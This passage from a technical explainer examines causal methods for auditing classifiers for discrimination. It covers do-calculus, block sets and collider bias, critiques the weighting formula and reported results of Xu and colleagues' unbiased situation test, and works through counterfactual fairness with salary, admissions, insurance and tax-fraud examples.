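The method depends on the auditor's list of proxies, and the experiment did not test whether an auditor can draw up a good one. The fields treated as proxies in the census data were recorded sex, recorded race and whether the person was over 40, so the experiment mostly repeated the attribute-flip test with several fields at once. Barach reports that the size of the score change identifies the changed decisions with an accuracy measure of 0.963, where 1 is perfect. But the score changes and the set of changed decisions come from the same two queries, so a high figure would be likely even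 if the list had left out an important proxy.

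## Using the graph to decide what to hold fixed

Any comparison of black and white people holds some facts fixed and lets others vary. The attribute-flip test fixes every input, so it missed the gap in the two-suburb example. Demographic parity fixes nothing, so it also counts differences in education, which the agency accepts as a reason for different pay. Xu and colleagues prove a theorem that lets an auditor read the right list of facts off the causal graph:

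P(Y = 1 | do(A = a), do(X = x)) = P(Y = 1 | A = a, D = d)

D is the set of direct causes of Y other than A, and X is again the set of all variables other than A and Y. The left side comes from the ideal experiment that defines the controlled direct effect. The right side is an ordinary rate among people with a given race and given values of the direct causes, so the effect is the difference between two such rates.

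In the salary graph, the direct causes of salary other than race are education and age. The auditor should therefore compare black and white people of the same education and age, and ignore suburb. In the hypothetical town where race had no effect on salary, this comparison avoids the false gaps within North and South.

### The proof in three steps

The proof uses do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting probabilities that contain do(). Each rule applies only if two variables are independent in a version of the graph with certain arrows deleted. Variables are independent if every path between them is blocked. Holding a variable fixed blocks any path through it, unless it is a collider on that path. A collider blocks the path unless the analyst holds it or one of its effects fixed.

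The first step drops the effects of Y. Rule 3 allows the analyst to delete do(suburb) if suburb and salary are independent once the arrows into suburb are gone. They are, because those arrows were suburb's only links to the rest of the graph. Moving people to another suburb therefore does not change their salaries. This step has to come first because replacing "set" with "seen" would make suburb an observed collider, and Rule 3 could no longer remove it.

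The second step drops everything else that is not a direct cause. Suppose parents' education affects salary only through the person's own education. Once an experimenter has set the person's education, changing the parents' education does not affect salary. Xu and colleagues justify this step with the Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of its non-descendants given its direct causes. But that condition concerns observed variables, and the variables here are still set. *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, by Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl, gives a "strong Markov condition" that covers this case. It says that once a variable's direct causes are set, setting any other variable does not affect it. Rule 3 would also justify the step.

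The third step replaces setting a variable to a value with observing that it has that value. Rule 2 allows this if, after the arrows out of the variable are deleted, the variable and Y are independent given the other direct causes. Deleting those arrows removes the variable's own effect, so any remaining association must have another source. For example, age affects both education and salary, but it doesn't link them here because the analyst already holds it fixed. A hidden common cause of education and salary would still link them. The theorem therefore assumes causal sufficiency, meaning that the data include every common cause of any two variables in them.

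Bareinboim and colleagues treat the equality in the third step as one of the conditions that define a causal graph without hidden common causes, so the theorem follows almost directly from the definition. An auditor can rely on the theorem only if the agency's graph is correct.

### Hidden variables and extra causes

Two corollaries make the theorem easier to use. The first drops the assumption of causal sufficiency and requires only that the auditor know all the direct causes of Y and hold them fixed. Hidden variables elsewhere in the graph then do not bias the comparison. For example, if school quality affects pay only through education, it cannot distort a comparison of people with the same education.

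Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2024) assume a similar condition in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, where they search data for the direct causes of an outcome. They assume that the data include all of these causes and none of the outcome's effects. The second assumption holds if the outcome comes last in time. An agency could use dates in the same way, since a suburb recorded before an employer set the salary cannot be an effect of that salary.

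The second corollary allows the auditor to hold indirect causes fixed as well, because they carry no further information about Y once the direct causes are fixed. This helps an agency that cannot tell which causes are direct. If it doesn't know whether age affects pay directly or only through work experience, it can hold both fixed.

Extra variables do not bias the result, but they can make an estimate from data less precise. In simulations by Maasch and colleagues, adjusting for every available variable gave 7.8 to 9.6 times the variance of adjusting for the direct causes alone in a linear model, and at least 12.6 times in a nonlinear one. With nine times the variance, an analyst needs roughly nine times as many records for the same precision. Adding a few indirect causes would probably increase the variance less, since the full set in these simulations also included variables that were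 not causes of the outcome.

The corollaries let Xu and colleagues sort all the variables other than A and Y into two groups. B contains the causes of Y that the policy identifies, and must include all direct causes of Y. C contains everything else.

| Variable | Relation to salary | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Direct cause | B |
| Age | Direct cause | B |
| Parents' education | Indirect cause, through education | B |
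| Suburb | Effect | C |
| Reading glasses | Neither, but age affects both | C |

The auditor holds the variables in B fixed, but not those in C. The variables are sorted with respect to Y, the actual outcome, and sorting them with respect to Ŷ, the classifier's prediction, would give different groups. If the policy fails to mention a real cause of salary, that cause also ends up in C.

The agency does not need the whole graph to be right. Analysts who learn a graph from data often can't determine the direction of every arrow. *Local Markov Equivalence for PC-style Local Causal Discovery* (Loranchet and Assaad, 2025) cites a result showing that, assuming causal sufficiency, analysts can still identify the controlled direct effect if they know the direction of every arrow that touches the outcome. A mistake about how age and education are related would therefore do no harm, but a mistake about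 suburb and salary could. If living in North helps people find better jobs, suburb belongs in B.

To check such judgements, Bareinboim and colleagues suggest asking, for each pair of variables with no arrow between them, whether changing one would affect the other if everything else stayed the same. For example, the agency could ask whether a worker's pay would change if she moved house and nothing else about her changed. In real cities, suburb may be both a cause and an effect of salary, which a graph without cycles cannot show. The agency would then have to split suburb into two variables, one for where the person lived before taking the job and one for where they lived afterwards.

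### Block sets for recorded decisions

In *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) address the same question for an analyst who has a file of past decisions. They call a set of variables a block set if it blocks every path between the protected attribute and the decision except the direct arrow, and contains no effects of the decision. Among people who match on a block set, a difference in decision rates across values of the protected attribute is evidence of direct discrimination.

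The first example is a university that admits 37% of women and 46% of men. The gap remains among applicants with similar test scores. The university admits 25% of women and 35% of men with low scores, and 55% of women and 65% of men with high scores. But women and men with the same score and the same major are admitted at the same rate. Women apply more often to computer science, which admits fewer people. Test score alone is not a block set, because it leaves the path gender → major → admission open.

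In the second example, major is a block set, and so is major together with test score. The two give different impressions.

| Major | Test score | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Low | 30% of 450 | 36% of 150 |
| Computer science | High | 50% of 300 | 40% of 100 |
| Electrical engineering | Low | 40% of 600 | 45% of 200 |
| Electrical engineering | High | 60% of 300 | 50% of 100 |

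Within each major, women and men have almost the same overall rate, about 38% in computer science and 47% in electrical engineering. But the university favours men among applicants with low scores and women among those with high scores. In computer science, men have a 6-point advantage among the 60% of applicants with low scores, and women have a 10-point advantage among the other 40%. The average advantage for men is therefore 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 10 = −0.4 percentage points.

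Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The gap within any group defined by a block set is a weighted average of the gaps within groups defined by all the direct causes. If no gap in the direct-cause groups reaches the legal threshold, no gap in a block set's groups will either. The analyst therefore needs to check only the full set of direct causes, which is also the set used in Xu and colleagues' first corollary. A smaller block set is still valid, but gaps in opposite directions can cancel out within its groups.

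Holding all the direct causes fixed can leave very few people in each group. In US census data, Zhang and colleagues found 376 groups with at least one person. The difference in the rate of high incomes ranged from 85 percentage points in women's favour to 67 in men's. It exceeded 5 points in men's favour in 90 groups and in women's favour in 49, but the average was only 0.4 points. Some of the largest gaps probably arose by chance in tiny groups, and the paper offers a looser criterion for small samples. The result was clearer in Dutch census data, where the only direct causes of having a well-paid occupation, apart from sex, were education and age. Men were more likely to have such an occupation in all 12 groups, by 6.2 to 43.5 points.

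### When a direct cause is hidden

The method can fail badly if the auditor cannot see one of the direct causes. Suppose half of all people are white (A = 1) and half are black (A = 0). Independently of race, half have a talent (U = 1) that no record shows. People get a degree if they are white or talented, so X₁ = A OR U. They earn a high salary if they have both talent and a degree, so Y = U AND X₁.

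| Race | Talent | Degree | High salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White | No | Yes | No |
| Black | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Black | No | No | No |

If an experimenter gave everyone a degree, salary would depend only on talent and half of each race would earn a high salary, so race has no direct effect on salary. But among people who already have degrees, 50% of white people and 100% of black people earn a high salary. An auditor who held only the degree fixed would report that employers favour black graduates by 50 percentage points.

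The cause is collider bias again. Race and talent both affect who gets a degree, so in this example a black graduate must be talented, while a white graduate need not be. Unlike suburb, the degree is a real cause of salary, and under the theorem the auditor should hold it fixed.

This does not contradict the theorem, because talent is also a direct cause of salary, so the auditor would have to hold it fixed too. Talented graduates of both races all earn a high salary, so the gap disappears among them. None of the graduates without talent are black, so the data allow no comparison within that group.

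A hidden direct cause of salary, such as luck, does not create this problem if it is unrelated to race, education and age, because it is then equally common in the groups that the auditor compares. Maasch and colleagues give two conditions for estimating the controlled direct effect. After the auditor adjusts for the observed confounders, the outcome must share no hidden cause with the protected attribute or with any mediator. Talent breaks the second condition because it affects both the degree and the salary.

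Holding another variable fixed can sometimes correct a misleading comparison. Suppose race affects which district a child grows up in, and the district affects the quality of the school. School quality and talent both affect grades, and talent also affects salary. If the auditor cannot see talent, grades may look like a direct cause of salary. Among people with the same grades, those from worse schools tend to be more talented, so holding grades fixed creates a false link between race and salary. Holding the home district fixed as well removes that link. Xu and colleagues use an abstract example of this kind to argue for including some redundant variables.

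The repair works only because the district lies on the path between race and school quality. In the degree example, no variable lies between race and the degree, so the auditor has none to add. Maasch and colleagues note that if nobody has measured any variable on such a path, no algorithm can recover the true effect, though an auditor may still be able to bound it.

### How complete a written policy is likely to be

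Xu and colleagues assume that the regulator's policy lists every direct cause of Y. This is plausible if written rules determine the outcome, as when a public employer sets pay by grade and years of service. It is very unlikely for salaries in an ordinary labour market, because a regulator lists only the reasons for unequal pay that it accepts. Ability, health and family contacts can affect both education and salary, and an agency's test records will rarely contain them.

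Experts also disagree about causes, and Maasch and colleagues describe causal knowledge in complex fields as often incomplete or contentious. Two of the papers discussed here treat the same US census data differently. In Zhang and colleagues' graph, which an algorithm learnt from the data, age is a direct cause of income. Xu and colleagues' simulated audit includes education, marital status, type of employer and working hours, but leaves out age.

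The 50-point error above is extreme because black people in that example never get a degree without talent. Suppose instead that 80% of talented white people and 60% of other white people have degrees, compared with 60% of talented black people and 20% of other black people. Among graduates of either race, 70% of the talented and 40% of the others earn a high salary. Then 57.1% of white graduates and 62.5% of black graduates earn one. This false gap of 5.4 points still exceeds the 5-point threshold that Zhang and colleagues take from British sex discrimination legislation of 1975.

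## The unbiased situation test, step by step and in a simulated audit

The theorem allows an auditor to compare black and white people of the same education and age while ignoring suburb. An analyst with a file of salaries can leave out the suburb column, but an agency auditing a classifier can't, because the company's program requires a suburb to make a prediction. In the unbiased situation test, Xu and colleagues therefore query the program with every suburb and average its predictions.

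### From a test record to a verdict

The agency first sorts the variables other than race and salary into B, the causes of salary that its policy names, and C, everything else. For each test record, it then:

1. keeps the record's values of B and queries the classifier with every combination of values of C, once for each value of A;
2. averages the answers separately for each value of A, giving each combination of C a weight;
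3. subtracts one average from the other;
4. flags the record if the difference, ignoring its sign, is at least τ, a threshold that the regulator sets.

Take the record of a black 40-year-old with a degree, and suppose the classifier gives these chances of a high salary:

| Race entered | Suburb entered: North | Suburb entered: South |
|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 40% |
| Black | 60% | 30% |

Suppose also that among 40-year-olds with degrees, three quarters of white people and one quarter of black people live in North. The average for white people is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 40 = 62.5%, and the average for black people is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 30 = 37.5%. The difference is 25 percentage points, so with a threshold of 5 points the agency would flag the record. The attribute-flip test would have found a difference of only 10 points in either suburb. The other 15 points arise because the classifier favours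 North and white people are more likely to live there.

Every 40-year-old with a degree gets the same verdict, whatever suburb is in the test record. White people in this group get it too, because the test ignores the sign. A test record only determines which group the agency examines, although Xu and colleagues present the method as a test of individual cases. An agency that wants to list the people who were harmed has to keep the sign.

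Xu and colleagues note that the running time grows in proportion to the number of test records. It also grows with the number of combinations of values of C. With 200 suburbs, each record takes 400 queries. If the classifier also uses ten yes-or-no variables that belong in C, each record takes 409,600 queries. The agency can reuse the answers for records with the same values of B, but the test could still be impractical if the company limits queries.

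### The wrong weights in the published formula

The result depends heavily on the weights in step 2. Xu and colleagues calculate the average with this formula, their Equation 1:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, B = b) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, B = b, C = c) × P(C = c)

The sum runs over all values c. The first factor is the classifier's output, and the second is the share of the whole population with the value c, which the agency might take from a census.

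The paper's own example shows that these weights are wrong. Three of the six highly educated people live in North and three in South, so each suburb gets a weight of 1/2. The classifier predicts a high salary for everyone in North and nobody in South, so the average is 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2 for both white and black people. The difference is 0, so all six predictions pass the unbiased situation test, just as they passed the flip test.

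The law of total probability, which gives the correct way to combine rates from subgroups, requires P(C = c | A = a, B = b) instead. This is the share with the value c among people of the same race and the same values of B. Two of the three white people live in North, but only one of the three black people does:

- White people: 1 × 2/3 + 0 × 1/3 = 2/3
- Black people: 1 × 1/3 + 0 × 2/3 = 1/3

The difference is now 1/3. Xu and colleagues use the same two fractions when they explain why the predictions are discriminatory, so the formula is probably a slip. But the algorithm's list of inputs also includes P(C = c), and an agency that followed the algorithm exactly would get the wrong answer.

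When both races get the same weights, the result is an average of the flip test's differences across suburbs, so it is zero for any classifier that ignores race. It can also leave collider bias in place. The table below adds two examples in which race has no effect on salary and the classifier's scores match the rates in the data. One is the hypothetical town where black residents seemed to have higher salaries within each suburb. The other is from *Assessing the Fairness of Classifiers with Collider Bias* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper. That example has 50 white people and 50 others, and 20% of each group earn a high salary.

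| Example | Flip test in each suburb | Same weights for both races | Weights that depend on race and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people | 0 and 0 | 0 | 33 points in favour of white people |
| Hypothetical town | 13 and 15 points in favour of black people | 14 points in favour of black people | 0 |
| Earlier version of the paper | 14 points in favour of white people, 11 in favour of others | 0.4 points in favour of white people | 0 |

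In the earlier version's example, the false gaps have opposite signs and almost cancel, so the formula seems to work. In the town, they have the same sign, and the formula gives a 14-point gap even though the classifier's average score is 50% for both races.

Weighting by P(C = c) is correct for a different question, which is how much each input contributes to a model's output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the inputs cause the output and that changing one input in a query leaves the others unchanged, so the weights should not depend on the changed input. Their example is a model with two yes-or-no inputs that always have the same value in the data. The model uses only one of them, but weights that depend on the input's value would also give credit to the other. Similarly, the right-hand column of the table shows a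 33-point gap between the races for a classifier that never uses race.

In a related result, *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that averaging a model's output over the values that the other inputs naturally have shows the direct effect of one input on that output. The published formula therefore shows whether the classifier uses the race field, averaged over suburbs. Some researchers object to the formula even for that purpose. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes their argument that such averages can mislead when inputs are strongly correlated. Such an average may include many combinations that hardly ever occur, such as black residents in a suburb where almost none live.

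### Public statistics for the correct weights

To use the correct weights, the agency needs to know what share of people live in each suburb for every combination of race, education and age. Two races, five levels of education and six age bands make 60 groups. With 200 suburbs, the agency therefore needs 12,000 shares, whereas the published formula requires only 200.

Each variable added to C multiplies the size of the table, because the agency needs to know how often each combination of values occurs. If the classifier also uses commuting time in four bands, the table grows to 48,000 cells. In a city with a million adults, the average cell would contain about 21 people, so many of the shares would be imprecise.

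A simpler table, of suburb by race alone, can produce a false result. Suppose the classifier predicts a high salary for everyone in North and nobody in South, and that 80% of graduates and 20% of other people live in North, regardless of race. Half of white people and a fifth of black people are graduates. Black and white people with the same education then get favourable predictions at the same rate, so the gap should be 0. But the simpler table would show 50% of white people and 32% of black people living in North. An agency that used those figures as weights would report an 18-point gap for graduates and non-graduates alike, because the weights reflect the difference in education that the agency meant to hold fixed.

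Privacy rules can also make the detailed table unavailable. The US Census Bureau sends its American Community Survey to about 3.5 million households a year, but it limits the geographic detail in the individual responses it publishes so that nobody can identify the respondents (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021, *Retiring Adult*). An agency might therefore have to ask the statistics office for a special tabulation. No census covers inputs such as browsing history.

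Census figures also describe residents rather than the applicants the company scores. If its black applicants come mostly from North, the census will give North too little weight for them. In the earlier version of the paper, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution of a collider may be unavailable and that inaccurate figures would make the result less reliable. They suggest estimating the distribution by sampling, but that would require some of the fieldwork the method is meant to avoid.

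### What the corrected average measures

With the correct weights, the test measures the gap in predictions between black and white people who have the same values of B. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) uses the term "conditional statistical parity" for the requirement that this gap be zero. For example, a court might have to detain equal shares of black and white defendants who have the same number of prior convictions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the formula as P(D = 1 | L = l, A = 0) = P(D = 1 | L = l, A = 1), where D is the decision and L is the set of "legitimate" attributes.

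Here the agency's policy determines which attributes are legitimate, but *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) notes that such attributes can reflect past unfairness. If schools have treated black pupils worse, comparing only people with the same education leaves that harm out of the result.

The unbiased situation test measures this gap in Ŷ while holding fixed the causes of Y. Xu and colleagues call the gap a controlled direct effect, but it is not the controlled direct effect of race on Ŷ. Every input to the classifier, including suburb, is a direct cause of Ŷ, so applying the theorem to Ŷ would require the auditor to hold every input except race fixed, which is the attribute-flip test.

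The gap equals the controlled direct effect on Y, the actual salary, if the classifier's score for each combination of inputs is the true rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a, B = b, C = c). Averaging those scores with the correct weights gives P(Y = 1 | A = a, B = b), and by the theorem, the difference between two such rates is the direct effect of race on salary. The scores can be wrong for particular suburbs, as long as the errors cancel out within each group with the same race and the same values of B. Under this condition, the agency can learn about discrimination in salaries without any salary data, because the model has learnt the salary rates from the company's past cases.

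Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) make a similar assumption explicit in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*. They prove that changing one input to a model reveals a direct cause of the real outcome if the model reproduces the outcome's probabilities exactly, the data include all relevant variables, and none of the inputs is an effect of the outcome. The plain flip test could therefore have detected a direct effect of race on salary if the company had not used suburb or any other effect of salary. The averaging is necessary only because the classifier uses inputs in C.

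High accuracy does not guarantee that a model reproduces these probabilities. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on simulated insurance data to predict the cost of damage to a car, and both were 98.6% accurate. In the logistic regression, the six inputs with the largest effects all described damage to the car or whether it was stolen, which are direct causes of the cost. The random forest ranked two accident variables and the cost of the other car above theft. In another experiment, they hid direct causes that had no link to any observed input. As the number of hidden causes rose from two to six, the agreement between the true direct causes and those the models appeared to use fell from 80–86% to 69–74%. Salaries have many hidden causes of this kind, such as luck.

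A model can also introduce a gap that does not exist in salaries. In the hypothetical town, half of the residents of each race earn a high salary. If the company uses only suburb to predict salary, the best possible scores are 71% for people in North and 35% for people in South. Since 60% of white residents and 25% of black residents live in North, their average scores are 56% and 44%. The unbiased situation test would correctly measure a 12-point gap in predictions, but the agency would be wrong to conclude that employers discriminate. If the company turned the scores into labels with a cut-off of 50%, the gap would grow to 35 points.

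Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, show that a cut-off can greatly widen a small gap. In their example, a company used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. A model that knows only gender gives women a score of 0.49 and men a score of 0.51. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires every man and no women, so a gap of 2 percentage points becomes 100. A cut-off can also hide a gap. If the scores were 0.10 and 0.40, the company would reject everyone. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that, given a standard causal graph without hidden confounders, the protected attribute has the same direct effect on the best possible scores as on the outcome. The proof does not extend to labels, so an agency should ask for scores whenever the company can provide them.

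The unbiased situation test can also miss a classifier's use of race. Suppose the company adds 15 points to every black applicant's score and 30 points to the score of every applicant who lives in North. If three quarters of white people and one quarter of black people with the same values of B live in North, the suburb effect puts black people 15 points behind on average. The two effects cancel, and the test shows no difference. The flip test would show that race changes every score by 15 points, so an agency whose rules prohibit any use of race also needs that test.

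*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) calls it racial bias when an insurer uses race to decide whom to insure, but only a racial disparity when the insurer uses ZIP codes without justification. The corrected unbiased situation test can detect a gap in either case but cannot show which input produced it.

### Results on synthetic and census data

Xu and colleagues first generated data in which they knew the direct effect and one variable was a collider. Across five trials, the average error was about 0.15 when their estimates held the collider fixed and 0.07 when they left it out. If the theorem's assumptions hold, leaving out the collider should remove the bias completely, so the remaining error presumably came from the estimation. The experiment supports the theorem, but it did not test the averaging formula, because the researchers removed the collider from the data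 directly.

The larger experiment simulated an audit with the Adult dataset, which comes from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey. The researchers treated 46,447 records of black and white people as the whole population and gave half of them to an imaginary company as training data. Race was the protected attribute, and the outcome was whether a person earned more than $50,000. They treated education, marital status, working hours and type of employer as the causes of salary. They then assigned each person a fictional suburb, based on race and salary, to act as a collider.

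They trained a decision tree, a support vector machine, a random forest and a neural network. Adding suburb raised accuracy from about 81% to almost 90% for all four. Always predicting a low salary would be right 75.9% of the time, because 24.06% of the people earned more than $50,000. A company would therefore have good reason to use suburb, even though suburb has no effect on earnings.

Xu and colleagues decided which people had experienced discrimination by comparing the salaries of black and white people with the same values of the four causes. They then measured each test's recall, the share of discrimination cases it flagged, and its precision, the share of flagged cases that were discrimination cases. The table gives averages for ten random samples, each containing 1% of the population, or about 464 people.

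| Classifier | Flip test: recall | Unbiased test: recall | Flip test: precision | Unbiased test: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 56.3% | 71.7% | 80.3% | 98.8% |
| Support vector machine | 74.1% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 81.0% |
| Random forest | 57.7% | 65.2% | 86.9% | 98.4% |
| Neural network | 67.9% | 69.2% | 82.8% | 97.2% |

The unbiased situation test had higher precision and recall for every classifier, and also in smaller samples of 0.1% and 0.5%. Precision rose by at least 11 points, but recall rose by only 1.3 points for the neural network. The unbiased test still missed between 11% and 35% of the cases, depending on the classifier.

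### Problems with the simulated audit

The experiment took its right answers from the salaries (Y), although the agency was auditing the model's predictions (Ŷ). Suppose a company trained a model on discriminatory salaries, but the model gave black and white people with the same education and work the same predictions. An audit that correctly found no gap would have a recall of 0%, because the salaries still contained discrimination. The results therefore show how well the method recovers discrimination in salaries by querying a model, and they depend on how closely the model's predictions match those salaries. They do not show how accurately the method audits the model.

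This choice also puts the flip test at a disadvantage. Every label that the flip test changes is evidence that the classifier uses race, but the experiment counts it as a false alarm if the salaries show no discrimination. Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026) use a more suitable design in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*. In some of their datasets, they control how much the protected attributes influence the ranking under audit, so they know the right answer for the system itself.

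Xu and colleagues had the whole population, so they could have made a similar check by running each classifier on all 46,447 records and comparing the average predictions for black and white people with the same values of B. With exact weights from the same population, the corrected test would match that comparison, because the two calculations are equivalent. A useful experiment would then measure how quickly the results deteriorate when the agency has only rough or outdated public statistics.

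The artificial suburb causes further problems. According to Xu and colleagues, one of the two suburbs, here called the rich suburb, contains only white people with high salaries. When the flip test changes the race of someone from the rich suburb, it creates a combination that the classifier never saw in training. The published weighting formula also creates such a combination for every black record, because it gives the rich suburb the same weight for both races. The classifier's answers then depend on how its type handles unfamiliar records. The correct weights would avoid the problem by giving the rich suburb no weight for black people.

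The reported figures also contradict the rule that assigns people to suburbs. Under that rule, the rich suburb can contain at most the 24.06% of the population who earned more than $50,000, but its reported share is 36.9%. The classifiers' reported accuracy of 90% doesn't fit the rule either. Predicting a high salary for everyone in the rich suburb, and for nobody else, would be wrong only for black people with high salaries. Ding and colleagues put $50,000 at the 88th percentile of income for black people in 1994, so about 12% of them earned more. Black people make up about a tenth of the records, so this prediction would be about 99% accurate. The researchers probably used a different rule from the one they describe, perhaps one that also put some white people with low salaries in the rich suburb.

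The test's reported precision is also inconsistent with the reported prevalence of discrimination. Xu and colleagues report that discrimination affected about 15% of the people in the dataset and that, for the support vector machine, the unbiased test flagged 39.37% of the non-discrimination cases. In a random sample of 100 people, the test would correctly flag about 13 of the 15 cases and wrongly flag about 33 of the other 85. Its precision would be 29%, not the reported 81%. A precision of 81% would require discrimination to affect about 65% of people, and the figures for the other three classifiers imply between 50% and 66%. The researchers may have used different thresholds in different parts of the experiment, but they don't state the value of τ.

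Xu and colleagues also use the audit results to rank the classifiers by fairness. Their "correction rate" is the share of discrimination cases that the test did not flag, which they interpret as cases the model corrected. Their "reversion rate" is the share of other cases that the test flagged, which they interpret as cases the model made unfair.

| Classifier | Correction rate (higher is better) | Reversion rate (lower is better) |
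|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 29.09% | 1.69% |
| Support vector machine | 10.05% | 39.37% |
| Random forest | 35.24% | 1.07% |
| Neural network | 31.48% | 2.76% |

The paper concludes that the random forest is the fairest classifier. But the correction rate is one minus recall, so the same unflagged cases count against the test in one table and in favour of the model in the other. The random forest ranks first partly because the test's recall was lowest on it. If the test missed discrimination by the random forest, the high correction rate reflects a failure of the audit, but if the model removed the discrimination, the low recall understates the test's accuracy. Comparing the classifiers' predictions across the whole population would distinguish between these explanations.

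The choice of dataset limits the results too. Ding and colleagues found that the size of fairness violations and the effectiveness of methods for correcting them change substantially with the income threshold. The median US income in 1994 was $26,000, so $50,000 was a high threshold, especially for black people and women. Few black people earned more than that, so the salary rates for black people in many groups with the same education and work would depend on a handful of high earners. Repeating the audit with several thresholds would show whether the unbiased test's advantage depends on the $50,000 threshold.

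## Building the record the person would have had

The unbiased situation test gives every 40-year-old with a degree the same verdict. A complainant is more likely to ask whether she herself would have received a better score if she were white. The attribute-flip test does not settle this, because it changes her race field and leaves everything else in her record as it was, including facts that her race may have influenced. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose changing those facts too. They call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every person with protected value a and other facts x,

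P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′. Here Ŷ(A←a′) is the prediction the person would receive if A were a′. Both sides refer to the same person, with the same unobserved remainder U, and the person's actual record serves as evidence about U.

Kusner and colleagues wrote the definition mainly for people who build classifiers, but an auditor can apply it to a finished one. For each test record, the auditor would:

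1. infer the person's unobserved remainder from the record (abduction);
2. change A (action);
3. recompute every variable that A affects, directly or through other variables, using the same remainder (prediction).

The result is the counterfactual record. The auditor then queries the classifier on both records and compares the answers.

### A taxpayer with another nationality

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give an example inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority uses people's income, on a scale from 0 to 1, to predict whether they have committed fraud. N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and the structural equation for income is

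income = 0.5 + 0.2N + U.

Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, and the classifier gives him a 20% probability of fraud. His remainder is U = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. Setting N to 0 gives an income of 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7. If the classifier also gives an immigrant with an income of 0.7 a probability of about 20%, Bob's case passes.

The paper mistakenly swaps two values here. It gives Bob's actual nationality as 0 and then sets N to 1, which would turn an immigrant into a local. The incomes are correct.

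Because the auditor adds the same remainder back, the 0.5 cancels out, and Bob's income as an immigrant is 0.9 − 0.2. The result therefore depends entirely on the assumed effect of 0.2. The equation also applies this effect to everyone, so an immigrant with an income of 0.9 would have 1.1 as a local, although the scale ends at 1.

### Counting the decisions that change

To summarise many such comparisons, Valério and colleagues use two rates from earlier work by Carreiro and colleagues:

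- positive switch rate = people whose prediction changes from 0 to 1 ÷ people whose original prediction was 0
- negative switch rate = people whose prediction changes from 1 to 0 ÷ people whose original prediction was 1

Suppose the tax authority's classifier flags everyone with an income below 0.6, and the auditor has eight test records.

| Taxpayer | Income | Flagged? | Income with the other nationality | Flagged? |
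|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local (Bob) | 0.90 | No | 0.70 | No |
| Local | 0.75 | No | 0.55 | Yes |
| Local | 0.70 | No | 0.50 | Yes |
| Local | 0.50 | Yes | 0.30 | Yes |
| Immigrant | 0.70 | No | 0.90 | No |
| Immigrant | 0.55 | Yes | 0.75 | No |
| Immigrant | 0.50 | Yes | 0.70 | No |
| Immigrant | 0.30 | Yes | 0.50 | Yes |

The classifier originally flags four people as suspects and clears four. It then flags two of the four it had cleared, so the positive switch rate is 50%, and clears two of the four it had flagged, so the negative switch rate is also 50%. The attribute-flip test would find nothing, because the classifier has no nationality field.

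Although the two switch rates are equal, every changed label treats the immigrant version of the record as the suspicious one. Both new suspects are locals whom the auditor turned into immigrants, and both people who escape suspicion are immigrants turned into locals. An auditor should therefore calculate the rates separately for each direction, as Valério and colleagues do in their experiments. "Positive" refers only to the label 1, which here marks the taxpayer as a suspect. For locals, the positive switch rate is 2 out of 3 and the negative switch rate is 0 out of 1. For immigrants, the positive rate is 0 out of 1 and the negative rate is 2 out of 3.

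### A model that uses race and passes

A classifier can pass the flip test and fail the counterfactual test, or the reverse. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a car insurer predicts accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else.

Let A be 1 for people of that race and 0 for others, let U be aggressiveness, and let the preference for red cars be X = A + U. Suppose a driver's accidents cost the insurer 100 × U. A linear model that uses only X will charge people of that race more, because being of that race raises X without raising accident costs. The model passes the flip test because it has no race field, but it fails the counterfactual test because changing A also changes X.

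A linear model that uses both X and A will learn the formula 100 × (X − A), which equals 100 × U. Changing only the race field from 0 to 1 lowers the predicted cost by 100, so this model fails the flip test. In the counterfactual record, X also rises by 1, so the two changes cancel and the prediction stays the same. A regulator that forbids any use of race would have to reject this model, even though it is the one that charges equally aggressive drivers the same amount.

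### Keeping what the regulator permits

The full counterfactual test is stricter than the agency's policy on salaries. In the agency's graph, race affects education, so a black applicant's counterfactual record may contain a higher degree. A classifier that rewards education would then fail the test, even though the agency accepts education as a reason for higher pay.

Kusner and colleagues offer a version for such cases, in which the analyst first decides which causal paths are unfair. The auditor then leaves the permitted variables at their actual values and recomputes only the others. For salaries, that means keeping the applicant's education and recomputing her suburb. Chockler and Halpern's test also restores the permitted inputs, but it recomputes the others with the bank's own rule. Kusner and colleagues' test instead needs an equation for how people come to live where they do. In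 the agency's graph, suburb depends on salary, which is missing from the test records, so the auditor would also need an equation for salary, or one that predicts suburb directly from race, education and age.

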